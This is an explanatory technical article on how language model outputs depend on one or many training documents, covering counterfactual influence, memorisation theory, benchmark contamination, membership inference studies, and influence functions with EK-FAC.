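# Reliance on specific training examples versus generalisation from many documents in language models

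## What it means for an answer to depend on few documents or many

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible next word in a text is. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of text, and it answers a question by producing likely words one after another. Some answers depend heavily on one or a few passages in that collection, while others depend slightly on each of thousands of passages and would hardly change if any one of them had been missing. This difference matters for determining whether a model has stored an answer or can work it out, for privacy and copyright, and for deciding which text to include in a training set.

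### Documents, completions and nats

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. A later stage, fine-tuning, uses much less text, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Once training ends, a model running on its own has only its parameters. Researchers in this field usually use "retrieval" to mean recovering something that training stored in the parameters, not searching the original text.

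A document here means one piece of training text, which researchers often cut to a fixed length. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses 512 tokens because longer pieces tend to cover several topics and are hard to interpret. Its sample of 5 million documents contained about 2.5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data for the two models it studied, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

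The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model produces in reply is the completion. Together they make up a query, whose dependence on the training data is in question. If a completion has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole completion is their product, 0.36. Such products become very small for long completions, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the log-probability is ln 0.36, or about −1.02. A completion of probability p carries −ln p nats of information, so this one carries about 1.02 nats and a completion of probability 1 carries none.

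A document's influence on a query is how much having the document in the training data changes the model's score on that query, commonly the log-probability of the completion. The direct way to measure it is to train models with and without the document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that an influence of 1 raises the log-probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. An influence of 0.1 would raise the probability of the completion above from 0.36 to roughly 0.40. Influence is negative when a document makes the completion less likely. Since a long worked solution and a short fact carry different amounts of information, Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the completion's information content in nats before comparing them.

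### Two questions and two extremes

One of the factual questions in that study is what the tallest mountain in the world is and how high it is. The 7-billion-parameter model answered that it is Mount Everest, in the Himalayas, at 29,029 feet. The model can't work out that height through skill, because it comes from a measurement. It can only learn it from text that gives the height, in feet or another unit.

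Another example is finding the slope of the line through the points (93, 28) and (74, 47). The slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, which is (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = 19 / −19 = −1. A model could in principle learn to answer this from textbooks, exercises and computer code that state the rule or apply it to other points, even if its training data never included these two points. Knowing how to carry out a kind of task, as opposed to knowing the answer in one case, is called procedural knowledge.

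Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes for how a model might answer a reasoning question like the one about the slope. It might rely on a small set of documents that contain the steps it needs. Influence would then be concentrated, with those documents contributing heavily and nearly all others hardly at all. Or it might draw on a broad range of documents that relate to the question more abstractly. Influence would then be diffuse, with each document contributing a little, and about as much to many other questions of the same kind. They propose that influence should be diffuse when the reasoning generalises.

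*Prototype Language Models* (2026), which proposes a model design that exposes traces of the training data behind each prediction, similarly suggests that memorisation should concentrate support on a few sources and generalisation should spread it across many. It adds that boilerplate, stock wording that recurs across many pages, should also spread support widely. Influence from many sources therefore doesn't prove that a model has generalised.

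Most answers probably lie somewhere between the extremes. Apart from famous quotations and other passages chosen to test for memorisation, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of copying in the answers they examined, and no answer for which a single document dominated. Influence declined gradually from the highest-ranked documents down. They also point out that reading an answer is not enough to tell where it came from, since the same words could result from anything from memorisation to creative problem solving.

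### Four things that can come apart

The contrast between few documents and many bundles together four separate properties of an answer:

- how much the most influential documents matter, in nats or some similar unit;
- how concentrated the influence is, meaning what share of the total those top documents supply;
- whether the same documents also influence many other questions;
- whether the influential documents contain the answer.

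All four agree at the extremes but can differ in between. Suppose, for illustration, that the top document for query A has an influence of 0.5 out of a total of 50, and the top document for query B has 0.05 out of a total of 1. A's top document has ten times the influence of B's, but it supplies 1 per cent of the total for its query, against 5 per cent for B's. Ruis and colleagues found a milder discrepancy. Individual documents had less influence per nat for reasoning questions than for factual ones, yet in the larger model the top documents held a somewhat larger share of the total influence for reasoning. They note that one would expect the reverse, and that noise may be responsible.

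Documents that do not contain the answer to a question can still help with only a narrow set of questions. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on small models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. In every case, most of the 60,000 top-ranked sentences did not contain the construction being tested. When the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the construction and retrained the models, accuracy on that phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while accuracy on other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3. Accuracy fell slightly more on related phenomena than on unrelated ones (2.2 points on average against 0.4).

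### Copying, correctness and understanding

A language model can reproduce a training passage word for word without depending on a few documents. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examined passages that the Pythia models, a family of open research models, could reproduce exactly, meaning that a model given 32 tokens of the passage produced the next 32 without error. The paper sorted these passages by likely cause. In recitation, which accounted for most of them, the model reproduces text that has many duplicates in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences. In reconstruction, it completes a predictable pattern, such as a list of rising numbers, which it can do perfectly even for a sequence that never appeared in training. Recollection covers the remaining passages, whose share grew from 4.49 per cent in the smallest model to 11.34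 per cent in the largest.

Of these, only recollection points towards dependence on one or a few documents. Even this evidence is unclear, because much of the recollected prose was legal or liturgical text of the kind that recurs with small variations. A model that recites a licence may have been trained on thousands of pages containing it, none of which had much effect by itself.

A model can copy a text exactly without any single document having much influence, as the opening line of *Anna Karenina* shows. Grosse and colleagues used the first half of the sentence, "Happy families are all alike", as the prompt for a 52-billion-parameter model and the rest as the completion. The 100 most influential documents all contained nearly identical wording. The top one, a review of another novel that quotes Tolstoy, had an influence of 0.009, which corresponds to a rise of less than 1 per cent in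 the completion's probability. The influence may be small partly because the model already rates the famous words as nearly certain, so no document can add much. This is one reason to divide influence by the completion's information content in nats.

A single training document can also affect a model's predictions on text that is worded differently. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that including a newspaper report of an ice hockey match in training improved models' next-token accuracy on another website's report of the same match by 6.7 percentage points. The two reports differed in wording but still had much of it in common. They suspect that larger models would show strong influence even between documents with no overlap in wording.

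Influence concerns the probability of a particular completion, whether or not it is correct, so wrong answers have influential documents too. Ruis and colleagues chose their 40 factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. A completion can also contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer. In the slope question, the completion correctly gave the ratio as 19/−19, then included a step of multiplying by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which would have given +1, but still ended with −1. An influence score for the whole completion covers both the incorrect step and the correct answer.

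People use "understanding" to mean several things, including a model's inner workings and its reliability on unfamiliar problems. Influence traces a completion to its sources in the training data and doesn't directly measure either of these. A set of documents might affect the answers to many slope questions in the same way because the model learns the rule from them, or because it learns the layout of a worked solution. Ruis and colleagues saw signs of both. They decline to conclude that reasoning in language models is robust, and they leave open the possibility that some of it is retrieval.

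### Widely repeated facts and rare documents

In everyday use, "memorising" covers two situations that differ sharply in how much one document matters. Many people know that Paris is a city in France, but few can say where they learned it. They may also remember a particular dinner in Paris, which happened once. Psychologists call memory for general knowledge semantic and memory for specific events episodic. Zhang and colleagues applied this distinction to language models. They said they wanted models to acquire semantic knowledge and avoid the episodic kind, because a rare document may contain private information.

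When thousands of documents mention that Paris is in France, removing one from the training data barely changes the model's predictions, because the rest teach the same thing. But removing the only document that describes an event also removes the information about it. The researchers measured this effect through self-influence, which is how much more accurately a model predicts a document's text after training on that document. One old press report printed in capital letters scored 0.65, a gain of 65 percentage points. A notice about new stock options scored 0.036. It was one of many that a website generated from a template by changing the company name and the figures. Such near-duplicates, documents that differ in only a few words, share the influence. Among some 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, self-influence tended to be lower the more near-duplicates an article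 had (a correlation of −0.39).

The analogy is limited, because a language model has no separate store for events, and the cases differ only in how much other training text carries the same information. Still, it helps explain how recalling a fact can depend on many documents. The height of Everest, from the two example questions, is among the most widely repeated facts, so recalling it may well depend on a great many documents, each with a small influence and nearly all stating the answer. The year the Beinecke Library opened, which Ruis and colleagues asked their larger model, is more likely to depend on a few. An answer that depends on many documents may therefore draw on many copies of one fact or many applications of one method, and counting the documents is not enough to tell which.

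### Why held-out tests fall short

A standard check for generalisation in machine learning is to set some questions aside, train the model on the rest, and test it on the ones set aside. A model that had only stored its training examples would fail. The check depends on keeping the test questions out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee when that data is trillions of tokens taken largely from the internet.

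SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs from public code repositories, is a prominent example of a benchmark compromised by memorisation. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original programmer's fix or details from the problem statement word for word. Models that had seen the problems in training were also more likely to solve them.

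Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data can leave reworded versions behind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items worded differently from a test question but whose solution is enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. These are lower bounds, because the search covered the data from later training stages but only 1 per cent of the pretraining text. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the reworded pairs.

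The same researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half they had held out. It did not rise on a related test of detective stories, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there. Training on documents that merely resembled MuSR questions in topic had almost no effect. A gain on unseen questions can therefore come from documents very close to the test, and may not extend to other tests.

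Newly written questions help rule out copying. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a study in which GPT-4's results dropped steeply on medium and hard competition problems released after its training data ended. Yet a correct answer to a new question doesn't reveal the source of that answer. A model that solves a new slope problem cannot have copied that problem, but it may have relied on one almost identical problem with slightly different points, or on ten thousand exercises that each taught it a little. The score would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about the training documents.

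## Retraining a model with and without a document

Researchers measure a document's counterfactual influence directly by training some models with the document and others without it, then comparing them. This comparison requires no theory of how a model works inside, and researchers use it to check methods that need less computation. Training the models takes so much computation that researchers have so far used this approach only with fairly small models or a limited set of chosen texts.

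### From the definition to an estimate

Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of a training document x on a text x′ as the difference between two averages:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training set, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is a score for how well that model predicts x′. E is the average over many random subsets and over the randomness of training. Self-influence is the case in which x and x′ are the same document.

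They use next-token accuracy for M, which is the fraction of tokens the model predicts correctly when it receives the real text up to each point and picks the most probable next token. An influence of 0.05 means that models trained with the document correctly predict five more tokens in every hundred than models trained without it. These influences are not on the same scale as influences on log-probability.

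The estimate takes five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train one model from scratch on each subset, with the same settings.
3. Score every model on the text x′.
4. For a given document x, separate the models whose subset contained x from those whose subset did not.
5. Subtract the second group's average score from the first group's.

Suppose four models trained with x score 0.52, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.50 on x′, and four trained without it score 0.44, 0.49, 0.42 and 0.45. The averages are 0.51 and 0.45, so the estimated influence is 0.06. The eight models also differ in which other documents they were trained on, but those differences are random and tend to cancel out as the number of models grows. Researchers can reuse the same models for every document in the training set by regrouping them according to whether they were trained on that document.

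### Why one pair of models is too noisy

Someone who had trained only the second model in each of those groups would have found a difference of 0.47 − 0.49 = −0.02, and might have concluded that the document is slightly harmful. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on exactly the same data produce different models. The difference between two such runs can easily exceed the effect of one document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes this variation between runs central to its account of influence.

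*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, considers two models trained in the same way on opposite halves of a dataset, so only one is trained on any given document. The difference between their scores on that document equals its self-influence on average, but a single pair gives an unreliable estimate because both the split and the training are random.

Averaging removes this noise slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many runs. If researchers also remove documents one at a time, every document needs its own set of runs. Measuring the effects of n examples to within a standard error of σ then takes on the order of n/σ² runs, as Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. For 50,000 examples and an error of 0.1, that is about 5 million runs. With random subsets, the number is on the order of 1/σ², however many examples there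 are. The one-at-a-time method takes many runs even on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times to measure the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. It used 50 random seeds, each with one run on the full training set and 50 runs that each left out one sequence.

Training models on random subsets makes the problem manageable, but it measures a slightly different quantity, which is the effect of adding a document to a random part of the training set. Fewer other documents there carry the same information, so the measured effect may be larger than the document's effect in the full set. Larger subsets better approximate the full set but leave fewer models trained without a given document. Feldman and Zhang used subsets containing 70 per cent of the training data as a compromise.

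Subtracting averages can also miss some effects. In a small curve-fitting example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal made predictions vary far more between training runs but barely shifted their average, so the point has little influence by the definition above.

### What 400 models per dataset showed

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three collections: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. They took the first 2,097,152 documents from each collection and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25 per cent of those documents. A given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Separate groups of just 96 models ranked the documents by self-influence in much the same order, which suggests that 400 were enough for the ranking.

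They then measured the influence of every training document on validation texts, which they had kept out of training. For a typical validation text, each document's influence was close to zero. For a few texts, one document or a handful had far more influence than the rest. The pairs below come from the news collection.

| Training document and validation text | Influence | Self-influence of the training document |
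|---|---|---|
| The same Reuters report on an archaeological dig, at web addresses that differ only in "http" and "https" | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| An Associated Press report on a book by Benedict XVI, almost word for word on two websites | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Two reports of one ice hockey match, with slightly different wording | 0.067 | 0.144 |
| Two reports of a turkey recall, one with much more product detail | 0.036 | 0.209 |

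The two scores are equal in the first pair because the texts are identical. In later pairs, influence falls as the texts share less. Many low-scoring pairs came from templates with many near-duplicates. Others shared only a standard opening or a stock phrase, such as the names of two health agencies. When influence was below 0.02, the researchers saw no relationship between the documents, so differences that small were probably noise.

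Scores for individual documents can be near zero even when their combined effect is large. If 10,000 documents each raised accuracy on a text by 0.00001, and the effects added up, together they would raise it by 10 percentage points, though each score would be too small to distinguish from zero. The result for typical validation texts is what one would expect if influence is diffuse, and it rules out strong dependence on any single document in the sample. But it doesn't identify the documents that helped or measure their combined effect.

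A high self-influence was usually necessary for a high influence on some other text, but not sufficient. Above a self-influence of about 0.4, a document's largest influence on any validation text dropped markedly. Many documents above this level were poorly formatted text that a model could predict only by memorising it, which did little to help the model predict other text. Others may have contained useful information that was not relevant to any validation text. Low self-influence does not always mean that a document was easy to predict from the rest of the data. The hardest documents, often garbled or in a foreign language, also had low self-influence, because even models trained on them predicted them badly.

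The training probably exaggerated the role of single documents. Each model went through its subset 60 times, whereas developers of large models typically use most documents only once or a few times. The models began to overfit after about five passes, when their accuracy on validation texts started to fall. On the news collection, they finally predicted 47.6 per cent of tokens correctly in their own training data and 31.1 per cent in validation texts. Self-influence grew with the number of passes, but it never rose above 0.2 for 85 per cent of the news articles.

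The researchers also used their own small models to measure which training documents helped predict 24,576 published outputs of Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on the whole news collection. The largest influences on these outputs were about half as large as the largest on validation texts. This is weak evidence that generated text depends less on single documents, because the sample of outputs was small and Grover's training data included many articles outside the 2 million in the study.

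### Why a good learner may need to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that dependence on a single training example can be necessary for accuracy on new cases, so it is not always a sign that the model stored something instead of learning from it. His argument concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph. A classifier has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but would probably get it wrong if trained without it. This is again self-influence, and Zhang and colleagues adapted their definition from Feldman's.

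Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, include different species seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few kinds are common and many are rare. A training set will therefore contain many examples that are the only one of their kind, and the learner may have no way to work out their labels from the other examples.

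Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, and that 89 per cent of all data belongs to common kinds. Another 10 per cent is divided among 100 unusual kinds, each making up 1 in 1,000 of the data. The last 1 per cent is divided among 1,000 extremely rare kinds, each making up 1 in 100,000. On average, about 37 of the unusual kinds and 10 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set, so about 47 examples will be the only one of their kind.

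Memorising the 37 examples is worthwhile because each gives the learner a chance of being right about a kind that makes up 0.1 per cent of future cases, or 3.7 per cent for all 37 together. Memorising the other 10 gains almost nothing, since their kinds make up 0.01 per cent of future cases in total. But the learner can't tell the two groups apart, because it has seen each kind once. It can either memorise all 47 or give up most of the 3.7 per cent, so the best policy is to memorise them all. The same reasoning applies to some wrongly labelled examples, as long as the label on a one-off example is more likely to be right than any other label.

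Feldman's general result puts a floor under the cost of not memorising:

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

The excess error is how much more often the learner errs on new data than the best possible learner would. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. In the example above it is about 0.79 in 1,000, and multiplying by 47 gives 3.7 per cent again. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the training examples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15 per cent when there are ten equally common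 labels. If no kinds had a frequency near 1 in n, where n is the size of the training set, not fitting such examples would add a negligible amount of error.

Retraining can test the theory's prediction that many memorised training examples each sharply improve accuracy on some unseen example of the same kind, and that most of the unseen examples affected depend on just one training example. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who later led the study of news articles, looked for such pairs of training and test images in three collections. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. They counted a pair if the training image had a self-influence of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct label on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

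They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, almost 9 per cent of the test set, and 774 of these depended strongly on a single training image. Which pairs pass the threshold depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 models, about 82 per cent of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

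Next they removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, and accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. The affected images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, so the removed training images had improved accuracy almost only on the few test images that resembled them, as the theory predicts.

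Some of this was copying, since pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those showed different but similar-looking scenes. A model that labels a new photograph correctly because of one similar photograph in its training data has generalised, though only slightly. Concentrated influence therefore doesn't prove that a model has merely copied.

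It is less certain how far this applies to language models. They predict a long series of tokens rather than one label, and the strongest pairs in the news study were copies or reports of the same event. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by proposing that models can combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases. If so, an answer could depend heavily on two or three documents, none of which contains it.

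### How near-duplicates hide memorisation

A document with near-duplicates in the training set can have a low self-influence even when the model has thoroughly memorised the text they share. Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of a document, and either is enough for the model to learn a phone number. Each copy has a self-influence of zero because the model still learns the number from the other one. The model would fail to learn it only if both copies were removed.

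Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested how much this matters. They further trained GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,500 short records, each a question with its answer. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 consisted of 100 original records and four near-duplicates of each, each made by replacing one random token in the answer. They trained 1,000 models, giving every record a 50 per cent chance of being in each model's training set, and computed the influence of every record on every other.

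They scored the model by its loss, a measure of prediction error based on log-probability, so the values are not comparable with the accuracy figures in the news study. Average self-influence was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for the records with near-duplicates. A unique record had about nine times the influence of the next most influential record. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because the other four versions had almost as much influence as the record itself.

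The researchers tested how much of each answer a model trained on all 1,500 records could reproduce when given only the question. They compared its answers with the originals using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share. The average was 0.07 for unique records and 0.36 for those with near-duplicates. The records with near-duplicates thus scored about five times as high, though they had about a third of the self-influence. Choosing records by high self-influence would therefore have missed the texts most at risk of leaking.

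The model could get a high BLEU score by memorising much of an answer's wording, even if it got the central facts wrong. For example, one question asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" comes from. The original answer credits a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz, in 1977. The model credited a wholesaler named John L. L. Smith, in the 1960s, but repeated the next two sentences nearly word for word and scored 0.50.

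Self-influence for records with near-duplicates fell to about a third of the level for unique records, which suggests that each further version still taught the model something. If any single version could fully replace the others, self-influence should have fallen to roughly a sixteenth, because only one in 16 of the models that lacked a given version had seen none of the other four. On average, these models had seen two. The dataset was small and artificial, and every record with near-duplicates had about five times the exposure of a unique one, so the fivefold difference in extractability should not be taken as typical of large training sets.

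The same pattern also appears in unaltered data. Zhang and colleagues found the correlation of −0.39 between an article's number of near-duplicates and its self-influence in ordinary news articles. Meeus and colleagues also trained 1,000 image classifiers on 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100. One photograph had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another photograph's influence on it was 0.6681. The second photograph was a near-duplicate that was already in the collection.

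Standard near-duplicate filters don't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements on a version of the web collection that several of them had filtered in an earlier project. The filter had removed only about 3 per cent of the documents, and the distribution of self-influence hardly changed. The filtered collection still contained pages that a website had generated from one template, changing only a person's name and school.

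A better test removes all related documents together and retrains the model, as Dai and colleagues did with sentences that support a grammatical construction. Researchers must know in advance which documents are related, because testing every possible group is impractical. Even 20 documents form more than a million groups.

### What retraining cannot do at the scale of current models

Repeating the news study with a large model would mean training 400 models, each on a quarter of the data, which would take about as much compute as training on the full dataset 100 times. Even 400 models would probably be too few, because one document tends to have a smaller effect in a larger training set with fewer passes. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many models.

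The largest effort of this kind so far is a privacy study, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a set of web pages, with up to 50 million pages in each training set. It tested whether an attacker could tell that a page had been in a model's training data by comparing the model's loss on that page with the losses of models trained with and without it. This works only if the page's self-influence is large enough to distinguish from noise.

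After a single pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the attack never reached 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For many pages, its prediction of whether the page was in the training data was close to chance and could change with the order in which the model saw the data. The attack did better when the researchers trained a model for ten passes, which supports the suspicion that the 60 passes in the news study inflated the effect of single documents.

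The attack could also identify training pages that the model was unlikely to reproduce. Of the 1,000 pages it marked most confidently as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been used in training. Hayes and colleagues estimated that it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 tokens of even the most exposed of these pages.

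Another approach is to make the same comparison for only some documents. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each model, one with extra texts scattered through its training data, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They chose at random which texts to insert and how many times to insert them, up to 256. Because many texts share one training run, a few models are enough to estimate the average effect of inserting a given type of text a given number of times.

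These experiments showed that a document's influence depends on the size of the training set and on when the document appears in training. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised a text less than those trained on 100 billion. The final model had no measurable memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered texts that appeared only in the last quarter better than those spread evenly throughout. An influence value measured in a small training set, or averaged over random orders, may therefore be wrong for a particular large model.

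The design can't show which of the hundreds of millions of ordinary documents in the training data influenced a given answer. The study's training runs were also much smaller than commercial ones. Wei and colleagues note that the Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in the study's largest run.

Attempts to speed up retraining have had mixed results. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, which cut training time by a factor of 720. They found 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100 this way, compared with 18,099 using full retraining. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, imitated the two groups of models inside one network. They assigned each training example a random half of the network's units and let the example change only that half, so the other half could stand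 in for a model trained without it. The method is fast, but training became unstable when they applied it to every layer of a language model.

Even with unlimited computing power, retraining would still show what a training procedure produces on average, whereas a person asking about a particular answer usually has one finished model in mind. That model came from one random start and one ordering of the data, and a model from another run might have answered differently. Outsiders usually can't retrain it anyway, because they lack the training data. Researchers with access to a large model's parameters and training data instead estimate influence from its gradients, which indicate how small changes to the parameters would affect its predictions.

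## Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates, from one trained model, how the model's score on a query would change if a document counted for slightly more in training. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. It needs no retraining, but it relies on assumptions that large networks violate, and it takes too much computation to be practical for them without further approximations.

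### From extra weight to log-probability

The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest possible average loss. Let θ stand for the full list of parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z, which is the sum of −ln p over its tokens. Training on N documents then minimises

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Let θ* be the parameters at the minimum. The influence of a document z follows in four steps, which Grosse and colleagues set out for language models:

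1. **Give the document extra weight.** Add ε × L(z, θ) to J, where ε is a small number. Setting ε to 1/N is the same as adding one more copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes a copy that was already there.
2. **Write down the condition for a minimum.** The gradient of a function, written ∇, is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the function rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum every entry is zero, so the new best parameters satisfy ∇J + ε∇L(z) = 0.
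3. **Find how fast the best parameters move as ε grows from zero.** Differentiating the condition gives H × dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). H is the Hessian of J, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one parameter increases, so the Hessian describes how the loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by it.
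4. **Carry the movement through to the query.** Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The raised T means taking the dot product of the two lists, which is done by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Multiplying the influence by ε gives the predicted change in log-probability.

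Suppose a model has a single parameter and was trained on 100 documents, and its average loss has a curvature of 2 at the minimum. Raising the parameter lowers the document's loss at a rate of 4, so the gradient of that loss is −4, and raises the query's log-probability at a rate of 3. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. One more copy of the document would raise the log-probability by 6/100 = 0.06, making the completion about 6 per cent more probable. If the curvature were 20, the other documents would limit the parameter's movement to a tenth as much, and the rise would be only 0.006.

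The inverse Hessian gives more weight to agreement between the document's gradient and the query's gradient in directions where the rest of the training data barely constrains the model. It makes this adjustment in every direction in which the model's billions of parameters can move. The simplest alternative is to leave out the Hessian and compare the two gradients directly.

With this formula, researchers can multiply the query's gradient by H⁻¹ once, then compute one gradient and one dot product for each document. Because the formula is a linear approximation, the estimated effects of adding and removing a document are equal and opposite.

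### What the estimate means for a large network

Large networks don't meet the starting assumption. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, since continuing would be expensive and could cause overfitting. A large network can also fit its data equally well with many different parameter values. The loss is then flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse and the change in the best parameters isn't uniquely determined. Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which reverses the sign of the estimate. In the one-parameter example, a curvature of −2 would make the helpful document appear harmful.

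Several studies had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. Juhan Bae, a co-author of the study by Grosse and colleagues, and others traced most of the error in 2022 to these two problems. They proposed that the formula, with small changes, approximates something other than retraining, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the parameters that minimise

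(1/N) × Σ D(new outputs on zᵢ, current outputs on zᵢ) + ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ denotes the parameters when training stopped. D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's outputs on a training document have moved from its outputs at θˢ. The last term penalises distance from θˢ, and the damping constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Differentiating as before gives a rate of change of −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), where I is the identity matrix. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is the curvature obtained by treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near θˢ. This curvature is never negative, and adding λI makes it positive in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

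The estimate therefore predicts how a finished model would change if it fitted the document slightly better while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible. A document that helped lead the model to a particular way of solving a task early in training might have a large effect in a retraining experiment but a low score here. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss such effects, including the formation of complex circuits and large-scale reorganisation inside a network.

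### EK-FAC

For a model with 7 billion parameters, G would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Earlier researchers avoided writing it out by using an iterative method called LiSSA, which often takes thousands of steps per query. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces G with a compact approximation that researchers compute once per model and reuse for every query.

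EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix. Even so, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, and its matrix has 16 trillion entries. But at each token, the layer's gradient is the product of two short lists, the 1,000 input values and the rates at which the loss changes with each of the 4,000 outputs. An older method, K-FAC, treats these lists as statistically independent, so it can build the layer's matrix from one small matrix for the inputs, with 1 million entries, and one for the outputs, with 16 million. Inverting these two gives the inverse of the layer's matrix.

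The independence assumption is only roughly true, and the eigenvalue correction removes part of the resulting error. The two small matrices define 4 million directions in the layer's parameter space. EK-FAC keeps these directions but re-measures the curvature along each one, using gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, as approximating G requires. To apply the inverse to a gradient, it splits the gradient into components along these directions and divides each component by λ plus the curvature along that direction.

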